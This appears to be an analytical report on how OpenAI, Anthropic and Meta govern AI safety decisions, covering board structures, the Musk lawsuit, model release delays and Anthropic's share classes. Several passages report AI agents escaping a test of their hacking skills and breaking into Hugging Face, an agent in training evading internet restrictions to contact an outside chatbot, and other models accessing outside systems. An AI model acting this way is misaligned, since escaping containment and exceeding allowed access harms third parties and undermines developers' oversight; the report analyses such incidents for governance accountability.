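The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on OpenAI Group's board, but he can attend all its meetings as an observer and receives the information its directors regularly get. At closing, the Foundation's seven other directors, including the rest of the committee, all sat on the board of the company the committee oversees.

This overlap weakens the Foundation's power to appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors. If the Group's seven directors approved a launch that plainly put revenue ahead of the mission, the Foundation could dismiss them all immediately, but its own board consists of the same seven people and Kolter.

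OpenAI says the overlap between the Foundation's board and OpenAI Group's board avoids "fragmented governance" and helps the mission and commercial success advance together. The attorneys general accepted it with conditions. Within a year of the recapitalisation, a second director must serve only on the Foundation's board. Most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, though the board itself decides who is. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their separate duties, which the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide.

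### Who could sue if the company broke the rule

Members of the public cannot sue OpenAI Group's directors for putting profit ahead of safety, and the memorandum gives them no rights because it applies only to the parties that signed it. Shareholders might be able to sue, but if the usual PBC threshold of 2% applies, a plaintiff would have needed about $10 billion of stock at closing. One could argue that the threshold covers only suits over balancing, and that any shareholder may sue over a breach of the mission-only rule. Either way, few investors have reason to ask a court to make their company more cautious at their own expense.

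The Foundation easily meets the threshold to sue and has a duty to care about the mission, but its directors would have to sue themselves. Because it chooses the whole board, it also fits Delaware's 2025 definition of a controlling shareholder. If it replaced directors to stop a profitable release, other shareholders might claim that it had knowingly harmed them. According to the memorandum, the mission-only rule governs directors' decisions. It is uncertain whether the rule would also protect the Foundation when it votes its stock.

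That leaves the attorneys general, who can enforce the duties of the Foundation's directors as they could with any charity. If the committee approved a dangerous model to please investors, or if the Foundation kept directors who ignored the mission, an attorney general could argue that the Foundation's directors had been disloyal to it. Bonta can also enforce the memorandum in San Francisco Superior Court, and OpenAI cannot withdraw from it without his office's written consent. His promise not to object to the recapitalisation depends on the accuracy of what OpenAI told him.

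These powers are considerable, but the attorneys general would probably use them late. A state would need evidence of why the directors approved a release, and judges are reluctant to second-guess a technical decision that directors can defend in good faith. To give the attorneys general some warning, OpenAI Group's senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's board twice a year. The company must also publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission, but it does not have to tell either state before it releases a model.

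Attorneys general also have other interests to consider. Much of the memorandum's preamble concerns the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings to California, and the first commitment listed is to keep its headquarters there. Jennings's office describes her as the representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity", though only Delaware's voters elect her.

### Whether the Foundation's control is real

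Critics doubt that the Foundation will act against the company. Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan, but warned that the Foundation's power to hire and fire directors would be "effectively meaningless" if those who sit on both boards were loyal mostly to the business. In that case, it argued, Class N would mainly strengthen those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. It added that the warrant might tempt the Foundation to favour speed over caution.

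The critics particularly regretted the nonprofit's reduced power over AGI. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI. The nonprofit could therefore have decided never to sell AGI. Under the new terms, the nonprofit has no special authority over AGI beyond the safety committee's approval and its power over the board.

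The attorneys general reply that they secured the most important points. Jennings said the commitments required "primacy for safety and security" and told the Financial Times that her office was willing to go to court. Bonta promised to watch the company closely. OpenAI says it has the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry and that the Foundation can replace directors at any time. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit more modestly in 2026 testimony, calling it a "grantmaking organization" and saying that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

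Calling the mission's protection "illusory" seems too strong, because no investor can buy control of OpenAI Group or force it to drop the mission, and the safety committee can lawfully stop a release. But the critics are right that the protection is weak against the company's own leaders. In November 2023 four directors of the nonprofit dismissed the chief executive but couldn't keep him out, and the 2025 structure makes a board less likely to try. Much depends on Kolter and on whoever joins him as a nonprofit director with no seat on the company's board.

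### Musk v. Altman

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, tried to enforce its promise himself by suing in a California state court in February 2024. He dropped the case in June and filed a new one in federal court in August. He and his company xAI eventually made 26 claims. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed many of them early on, including one that the defendants had breached their fiduciary duties to OpenAI. Musk had played no direct part in OpenAI for years, so she held that any right to sue had to come from an interest in its assets.

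Musk's main surviving claim was breach of charitable trust. A charity can spend a general donation on any of its purposes, but it may hold a donation given for a specific purpose in trust for that purpose. Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, including $12.7 million for office rent. He said he gave it on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source.

Musk also asked for an order to stop the conversion while the case continued. The judge thought the balance would tip in his favour if his gifts had created a trust (Fortune, 2025). But she refused the order in March 2025 because whether a trust existed was "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

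#### Could a donor sue at all?

OpenAI (2025) argued in its motion for summary judgment that Musk had no standing. Most of his donations had gone through donor-advised funds at Fidelity and Vanguard. Donors to these funds give up ownership of their money and can only recommend which charities receive it. The rest went through YC.org, which accepted donations for OpenAI until it had its own tax exemption. OpenAI therefore argued that Musk had never legally given it any cash. It cited a federal appeals court's rejection of a similar suit by a donor to a Schwab fund, and *Holt* (1964), in which the California Supreme Court wrote that only someone with a definite interest in a trust's property can object to its use.

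Gonzalez Rogers read *Holt* the other way. Before *Holt*, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. The *Holt* court extended that right to others with a special interest, partly because attorneys general cannot watch every charity. In 2005, a California appeals court applied the same reasoning to a donor after the UCLA Foundation accepted money for a professorship in heart surgery research and did not appoint a qualified person. The *Restatement (Third) of Trusts*, an influential summary of the law that California courts often follow, now lists the donor who creates a trust among the people who may sue.

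She also rejected the argument that Musk could not sue because he had given through intermediary funds. The Schwab donor had complained about his fund's fees, whereas Musk was suing the charity that received the money. Musk's funds had passed on his gifts whenever he asked. She wrote that a contrary ruling would weaken the enforcement of a large number of charitable trusts.

Whether Musk had attached conditions to his donations was a question of fact, and the evidence was mixed. In September 2017 he threatened to stop giving unless OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, and Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. That November Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in his private notes that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk. But Musk had also proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company, and he did not respond when Altman sent him the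 draft terms of the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018.

#### The verdict

The trial in Oakland began in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give the nonprofit up to $150 billion, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company.

On 18 May, after less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, so they never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge immediately adopted it and dismissed his claims (Associated Press report in OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The time limit for the trust claim was three years, so Musk had to show that he could not have discovered the breach before August 2021. He dated it to 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion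 and, he said, the profit caps were removed. OpenAI pointed to 2019, when it announced its for-profit subsidiary. The claim that Microsoft had aided the breach also failed, because it depended on the claim against OpenAI (Local News Matters).

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge warned that he might struggle, because the date he should have known is a question of fact and she thought substantial evidence supported the jury (The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) described an appeal as already under way in July, but that appeal is in a different case, xAI's suit over trade secrets.

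#### What the case settled

The verdict settles very little about who can enforce a charity's promise, but the January ruling on standing is more useful. It supports donors who gave money for a specific purpose and want to sue in California, even if the money went through a donor-advised fund. It does not help people who gave nothing or gave without conditions. Other courts need not follow this trial judge's reading of state law, and an appeals court could reject it.

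The time limit is a serious obstacle even for donors who have standing. OpenAI changed gradually, with a capped-profit subsidiary in 2019, an exclusive licence for Microsoft in 2020 and increasingly large investments after that. A donor who sues at the first step has little harm to show, but may run out of time by waiting until the change is obvious. California's attorney general has ten years to bring such a suit, so Bonta could still have challenged the 2019 transfer of staff and technology out of the nonprofit when he chose to negotiate the memorandum instead.

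There is also a reasonable case against letting donors enforce a charity's mission. OpenAI called Musk a "frustrated commercial competitor", and he did own a rival AI company that had quietly dropped its own public benefit status. The *Holt* court itself warned against harassing litigation. But Musk was asking for the money to go to the charity. His suit also made public Brockman's notes and sworn testimony from the directors who oversee safety, which a year of private talks between OpenAI and the attorneys general had not done.

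## Decisions boards faced between safety and revenue in 2026

Musk's lawsuit also produced sworn evidence of how OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee uses its power to stop a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified on 12 May 2026 that it had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. Many other times, the committee delayed a model by asking for more data before its final review. Kolter said the company had never pushed back.

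The dates of the two requests, the reasons for them and the models involved are not public. The committee existed before the October 2025 restructuring, so it may have made the requests before it had its present powers. Managers did not push back, perhaps because they respect the committee's authority or because the delays were too short to cost much. Still, Kolter's sworn testimony is the best evidence from any AI company that a body with no duty to shareholders has delayed a product.

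### What directors knew about the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's controls failed in July, when its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Blue Bell and Boeing cases showed that a court reviewing a board's oversight looks first at which warnings reached the directors.

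| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew | Public evidence that directors knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet | None |
| 27 June | A security alert led to the agents; on-call staff let the test continue | None |
| 5 July | Staff opened a security incident after the agents crashed a server, then resumed testing on 7 July | None |
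| 19 and 20 July | A new alert led staff to connect the agents to the attack | None |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | OpenAI said it was briefing the committee |

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The 27 June decision appears in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

In its 21 July statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new controls over its research systems, but did not say when the briefings began. Staff had linked the agents to the attack only the day before, so "regularly" may refer to earlier briefings on related matters or to briefings the company planned to give. On 24 July a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the committee was overseeing the company's review.

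The earlier warnings probably never reached the part-time directors, since they do not seem to have reached even the managers who handled the July outage. OpenAI admits that those managers did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen it in May. OpenAI's August account discusses such failures at length but does not mention the board of directors or the committee.

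OpenAI asked two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, Fortune (2026) reported. That period excludes the May sightings and the June decision to continue. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained to OpenAI that it had allowed testing to continue after both alerts and had not answered key questions he sent on 10 August.

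OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A board committee cannot work that fast, so its useful role is to approve such rules in advance and check that staff follow them, which requires people who can look at the systems between meetings.

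### OpenAI's pauses and releases

OpenAI slowed its work in August because of the attack and because it thought Astra, a new model, might have critical hacking abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models meant for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI wrote that its security work came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure, and it has not credited the pause to the committee.

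On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had critical cyber abilities, and began releasing it that week. The committee has the final say over new releases, including this one, according to CNMO科技's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese summary of news reports. The committee must therefore at least have allowed the release. By 10 September Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents.

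The release was hard to reconcile with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe enough to develop and sell. OpenAI had intended to add safeguards for critical models to the framework before any model reached that level, but Not For Private Gain found that it had not done so when it rated Astra critical. The framework dated from April 2025 and did not mention the committee's power to stop a release, though OpenAI had promised in August to update it. OpenAI did protect Astra with isolated test environments, restricted network access and extra monitoring, but the committee had no published standard for judging those measures, so outsiders cannot tell whether it applied a strict one.

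A second pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training had got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate software tools.

OpenAI next held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns raised by the company's own researchers. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The lost revenue is unknown, but it was probably smaller than the cost of withdrawing a product, because OpenAI could keep selling the earlier Astra.

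The company's researchers, its managers and the committee may all have contributed to that decision. A committee that never votes against a release can still have influence if managers hold back models they expect it to reject. But the public record would be the same if managers had made the decision alone and told the committee afterwards.

Another of the year's delays came in June, when the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns and to have access approved customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). The request did not stem from OpenAI's special structure, and an ordinary company could have received the same one.

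### The duties due by late October

OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware gave it a year from 28 October 2025 to find a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board. By early September it had not found one. In July it had added David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the bank BNY, to the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. Both banks are OpenAI customers.

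OpenAI met the duty on 9 September, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and safety committee. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He also advises the US government's AI testing centre, where he will stay out of matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations.

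Christiano's appointment gives the committee technical knowledge and an independent voice. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. But his appointment did not reduce the overlap between the boards. OpenAI had said that an existing director would "transition" to the Foundation's board alone. It added a new person instead, so nine of the Foundation's eleven directors sit on both boards, compared with seven of eight at the restructuring.

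The second duty is to publish a report at least once a year on the company's progress towards its mission. OpenAI had published none by early September. The first was due by late October, and whether it appeared on time is unconfirmed. The agreements do not require the report to describe the safety committee's work, so OpenAI could meet this duty with a report mostly about grants and products. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to include the committee's delay requests, the warnings it received and the resources it is given. The group also wanted to know whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

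The company must give the OpenAI Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, but the agreements set no minimum number of oversight staff. The first senior hires the Foundation announced included a finance chief, a director of operations and people to run its grant programmes, and it was looking for an executive director. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of anyone employed to help the Foundation oversee the company. The committee may borrow staff from the company, but they would be checking the work of their own managers and colleagues.

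In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, calling the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He also accused the company of putting growth and fast development ahead of safety. If the suit relies on the 2025 agreement, it will test whether a state can enforce OpenAI's special duties. If it relies on laws that apply to every AI developer, Bonta could have brought much the same case against a company with an ordinary board.

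### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures kept the risk acceptable. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment to pause. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer stop development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

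Under the previous version of the policy, from May 2025, the board approved changes in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees could therefore advise against dropping the promise but had no veto. Such consultation stays private unless the company or the trustees choose to describe it.

The Trust had a stronger, indirect way to influence the decision through the directors it chose. Chris Liddell's appointment on 13 February gave it three of the six directors. If the board voted after that date and the chief executive had no casting vote, those three could have blocked the change by voting together, because a tied motion fails under Delaware's default rule. Since the change passed, at least one of them must then have supported it or missed the vote. A later version of the charter gave the chief executive a casting vote, and the version in force at the time might have done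 so too. The Trust's delay in choosing a majority of the directors mattered most in decisions like this one.

The argument for the change is that if one careful company stops, less careful ones take the lead and nobody is safer. Anthropic's public benefit purpose allows its directors to reason this way. The objection is that the promise was meant to resist competitive pressure, and it gives little protection if it lapses when rivals are close, because in this industry they usually are. The earlier version had already weakened the promise by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones.

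Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, gained access to other organisations' systems during tests. On 31 August Anthropic announced that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It is unclear who ordered this. Under the May 2025 policy, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether training or deployment could proceed, then shared their decisions with the board and the Trust. If version 3 of the policy kept that arrangement, the pause was probably a management decision.

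### Meta, where the founder has the votes

Meta has no trust or nonprofit above its board. Its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, holds a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each, so he can replace any director who disagrees with him. Yet in September, ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg had cited Meta's delay of its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

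Zuckerberg had business reasons for caution. One of Meta's models had broken into another company's systems during testing, and a model that did the same to customers could bring lawsuits and new regulation. He also bears a large share of any loss. Votes backed by a financial stake can therefore produce a safety delay if the danger also threatens the company. Owners have less reason to delay if the harm would fall mostly on other people, as in the earlier example of the $1.5 trillion company. Meta's directors could not have forced the delay if Zuckerberg had opposed it.

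### How companies' written safety rules score

Comparing written rules is easier than comparing decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the safety policies of twelve companies from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, most of them adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. One or two researchers gave the first scores, and two others checked them for consistency. The researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores, with the passages they relied on.

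Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median was 18%. On governance, Anthropic scored 49%, G42 of Abu Dhabi 38%, OpenAI 35% and Meta 15%. Scores for oversight varied much more.

| Criterion | Highest marks | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| A board committee that oversees risk | OpenAI 90%, Naver 90%, Anthropic 25% | 10% or less |
| An oversight body outside the board | Anthropic 75% | 10% or less |
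| A senior executive responsible for risk | Anthropic 75%; Cohere, G42 and Microsoft 25% | 0% |
| Internal audit of AI risks | Microsoft 50%; Anthropic and G42 25% | 10% or less |

OpenAI scored 90% because its framework lets the safety committee demand information and lets the board reverse managers' decisions. Naver, a South Korean internet company with no comparable nonprofit above it, also scored 90% because its board or risk committee makes the final decision. An ordinary company can therefore promise as much board oversight as OpenAI does. Anthropic scored 75% because its policy gives the Trust the right to receive safety reports and be consulted, but no veto.

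The marks measure what companies promise. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may do more or less than it publishes, and that they did not judge the quality of the promised processes. They work at SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework. They marked Anthropic's May 2025 policy, so the scores do not reflect the company's decision to drop its promise to pause. OpenAI's mark is based on the document that was already out of date when the company released Astra.

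The law covers only some of developers' safety promises. California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million when a developer breaks its own published framework. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, and OpenAI published one in May 2026 to satisfy SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's compliance document omits the older framework's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches critical ability. Directors who approve two documents can therefore leave the most expensive promises in the one that is harder to enforce.

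### What the White House accord asks of boards

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that day that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The request for a board committee may change little at OpenAI, which already had a safety committee. At Meta, members of such a committee would owe their seats to Zuckerberg, so they could advise him and question his staff but could not outvote him. The accord does not change who elects directors or whose interests they serve.

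A safety committee could still make a difference through ordinary company law. Once it receives safety reports, the board's directors can no longer say they weren't told. The committee's minutes would record which warnings arrived and what the directors did about them, and shareholders with a proper purpose can ask to inspect those minutes. If the directors ignored a warning, they could face the kind of claim that Boeing's shareholders brought.

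The promise of outside assessment has moved faster. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first assessors and linked their work to the accord. Apollo will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

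### What the delays reveal about the structures

| Decision | Who publicly made or prompted it | Known cost | Part played by a special structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two formal delays, before May | The safety committee | Not disclosed | Direct |
| OpenAI's staggered release of GPT-5.6, June | The US government | Slower access for customers | None known |
| OpenAI's August pause | The company | Two weeks of some training; largest run on hold until 28 August | Unknown |
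| Anthropic's summer pause | The company | Several weeks of some training | Unknown |
| Meta's delay of Muse | The company | Not disclosed | None exists |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | The company, after its researchers raised concerns | The planned October release | Unknown |

All three companies delayed something, so the delays alone cannot show that a nonprofit or a trust makes a company more careful. The companies also faced similar pressures, since all of their models had broken into outside systems and regulators and the press were watching. The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra as part of a wider industry push to slow down. An ordinary board could have justified each of these decisions as protecting the company's long-run value.

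Such a delay should change an observer's mind only a little. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that an observer thinks there is an even chance that OpenAI's structure affects its decisions. The observer expects a pause after an attack like the one in July 90% of the time if the structure does affect decisions, and 80% of the time if it does not, because most companies would pause after such a public failure. Seeing the pause should then raise the observer's confidence only from 50% to about 53%. If an ordinary board would have ordered the delay just 10% of the time, seeing it would raise that confidence to 90%. No delay whose circumstances are public is clearly one that an ordinary board would rarely have ordered. Kolter's two requests might qualify, if the company would otherwise have released the models at once, but nobody outside the company can check.

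The public record is also lopsided because companies have good reason to announce a pause, which makes them look responsible, and little reason to announce that directors approved a release over their safety staff's objections. Kolter's two requests became public only because a lawyer questioned him in court. If OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's trustees ever argued for a delay and lost, the evidence would be in minutes that neither company has to publish.

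## Anthropic's stock market listing, autumn 2026

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its stock market listing on 26 October 2026. *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's governance as "novel". The Long-Term Benefit Trust keeps the power to elect most of the board, and a new company owned by the founders receives 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything else shareholders decide. Anthropic amended the prospectus on 2 November. It sold its shares at $83 each, raising a record $81 billion, and trading began on Nasdaq on 19 November.

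Anthropic also made the Trust's founding agreement public, after keeping it private for three years. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists it among 33 exhibits, along with the charter and the founders' agreement. Outsiders can now check the terms that AI Lab Watch asked to see in 2024. They can learn less about Anthropic's commercial contracts, because the company blacked out large parts of them.

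### The five classes of stock

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| F | The founders' company, one share | 50.1% on general matters | None |
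| T | The Trust, one share | Elects and removes most of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Only Class A shares were for sale in the offering. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, an article on insiders' holdings, lists Dario Amodei's 241.9 million shares as 3.2% of the class, which implies about 7.5 billion Class A shares. The single Class F share carries about as many votes as all of them together, and its votes rise to match if Anthropic issues another billion Class A shares.

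Class N gives Amazon and Google a full claim on profits but no say in ordinary shareholder votes. (OpenAI also has Class N stock, but its nonprofit uses it to appoint OpenAI's board.) A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. Such sales divide the public's 49.9% of the votes among more shares and don't change the founders' 50.1%. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic also put 846.8 million Class N shares into its own Public Benefit Fund. These shares are about 5% of the company and were worth about $70 billion at the offering price.

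### The founders' company

Founder LLC, which holds the Class F share, has seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often listed as a co-founder, is not a member, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes.

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each remaining member has one vote on how to use the Class F share, whatever their job or wealth. The majority directs the whole 50.1%, so any four founders can decide a shareholder vote against the wishes of the other three and every outside investor.

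Suppose a shareholder proposes that Anthropic publish its reasons for each model release. Four founders oppose the proposal, while the other three and all outside holders of Class A shares support it. Each founder's personal shares carry about 1.6% of the general votes. The four opponents cast 50.1% through the Class F share and about 6.4% through their own shares, so the proposal fails by roughly 56.5% to 43.5%.

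If the members cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes divide in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. For example, if six remaining founders split three to three and 70% of the Class A votes favoured the proposal, 70% of the Class F votes would too, so the public would decide the outcome.

The number of people needed to control the Class F share falls as founders leave. Control takes four votes when the LLC has six or seven members, three when it has four or five, and two when it has three. The share disappears only after the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. So two people could direct a majority of the general votes at a company worth more than a trillion dollars, as long as a third founder stayed a member.

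The founders can also give away their wealth without giving up this control. Each has promised to donate 80% of their Anthropic stock, and Lichtenberg notes that even a founder who gave away 98% would keep a say over the Class F share. Dario Amodei also holds irrevocable proxies to vote 4.6 million donated shares that belong to donor-advised funds. These are too few to change the outcome of a vote, but if founders attached similar proxies to larger gifts, they would also keep their personal votes after donating the stock.

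### Who chooses the seven directors

General shareholder votes fill three of the board's seven seats, and four founders acting together can decide those votes. The other four seats belong to the Trust, but accounts differ on whether it fills all four freely. According to some, it elects three directors by itself and nominates the fourth, whom a board committee influenced by the founders must approve.

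According to the prospectus, the directors whom Class T elects "together will constitute a majority" of the authorised board, which means at least four of seven. But Anthropic also writes that the Trust "generally" has the power to elect and remove them, which leaves room for an exception. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, thezvi calls one of the Trust's seats "trickier" than the others. The most likely reading is that all four are Class T seats and one carries an extra condition. Whether that condition is a committee's approval is unconfirmed.

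The condition could matter a great deal because one of the Trust's four board seats was empty in early October. If a committee can refuse the Trust's candidate for that seat, the Trust can be sure of only three seats on a six-member board. Dario Amodei would break a tie if the listed company's charter kept his casting vote.

#### A founder on the nominating committee

Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to choose a listed company's board candidates, but it exempts a "controlled company", where a single holder or group has most of the votes for directors. Anthropic claims this status because the Trust, which is supposed to check the founders, elects most of its board. The Standard reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of its founders, on the nominating and governance committee, which helps select directors.

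#### The safety and risk committee

Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's new safety and risk committee. The Trust elected both directors, but it is not part of the committee and does not direct it. Under Delaware's default rules, a committee of two can act only if both members attend and agree, so either could block a decision.

Anthropic's committee is weaker than OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in one respect. Its two members are company directors, who must balance safety against shareholders' financial interests like the other directors. OpenAI's committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair has no seat on the company's board. It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic's two members can stop a release without the full board.

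#### What the directors and trustees bring

The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but the directors they elect, who vote on releases, may have one. Hastings held 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the offering price, and a donor-advised fund that he set up had expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more. Liddell proposed to buy about $3 million of stock himself. Owning shares is not in itself a legal conflict.

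According to the prospectus, the Trust is meant to include people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Lichtenberg lists four trustees, Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine, Ben Bernanke and Christopher Stubbs, and one vacancy. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who joined in January, is not on the list, so Stubbs's arrival in October apparently did not fill every seat. None of the four made a career in AI safety, which supports thezvi's conclusion that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

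### Four votes, step by step

The prospectus sets the percentages for ordinary votes. For mergers and amendments, the table applies Delaware's default rules to Anthropic's classes of stock, but the charter can require higher percentages.

| Decision | What the board must do | What shareholders must do | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elect an ordinary director | Nothing | Give the candidate the most general votes | Any four founders |
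| Remove a Trust director without cause | Nothing | Vote the single Class T share for removal | The trustees |
| Merge with another company | Approve by a majority of directors present | Approve by a majority of all general votes | The Trust's directors, if they are a majority; any four founders |
| End the Trust's power by amending the charter | Propose by a majority of directors present | Approve by a majority of all general votes, plus Class T's own vote | The same people, and the trustees |

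If four founders support a candidate for an ordinary seat, that candidate gets at least 50.1% of the votes, so no rival can win. Even an investor who bought every Class A share, which would cost more than $600 billion at the offering price, would hold 49.9% of the general votes and could not elect any director.

Four founders can also remove an ordinary director under Delaware's default rule, since 50.1% is a majority of the votes that could be cast. They could vote Dario Amodei off the board, but dismissing him as chief executive would take a vote of the directors.

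The trustees decide whether to remove one of the Trust's own directors. If they decide by simple majority, three votes are enough, whether the Trust has four members or five. The founders' one possible way around the trustees is the gap in Delaware's rules on removal with cause. Their company's 50.1% seems to be enough to remove a Trust director for serious misconduct, although the trustees would choose the replacement.

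#### A merger

A larger company might offer to buy Anthropic through a merger. If all seven board seats are filled and every director is present, four directors must approve, so the Trust's four directors can block the deal. If the board approves, the founders' company can provide the required majority of shareholder votes by itself. Public shareholders can't override the board's refusal or block a merger that the board and the founders' company support. Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, which ordinarily carry no vote on a merger.

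The empty seat weakens the Trust's position. If only six directors sit and the chief executive breaks ties, the three ordinary directors could approve a merger that all three Trust directors oppose, and four founders could then adopt it.

Like the charity's special share in the earlier example, Class T could disappear in a merger unless Anthropic's charter requires the Trust's consent. The trustees' simplest protection is to keep four directors on the board.

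#### Ending the Trust's power

An ordinary amendment cannot end the Trust's power without its agreement, even with the founders' 50.1%, because Class T votes separately on changes that harm it. The Trust's directors could also decline to propose the amendment.

However, Anthropic had always let a large majority of shareholders override this veto. One of the two ways to do so under the November 2025 charter required separate majorities of the founders' stock and of two groups of preferred stock. None of the listed company's five classes of stock is preferred, so Anthropic had to change or drop this option.

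### Can founders and employees overrule the Trust?

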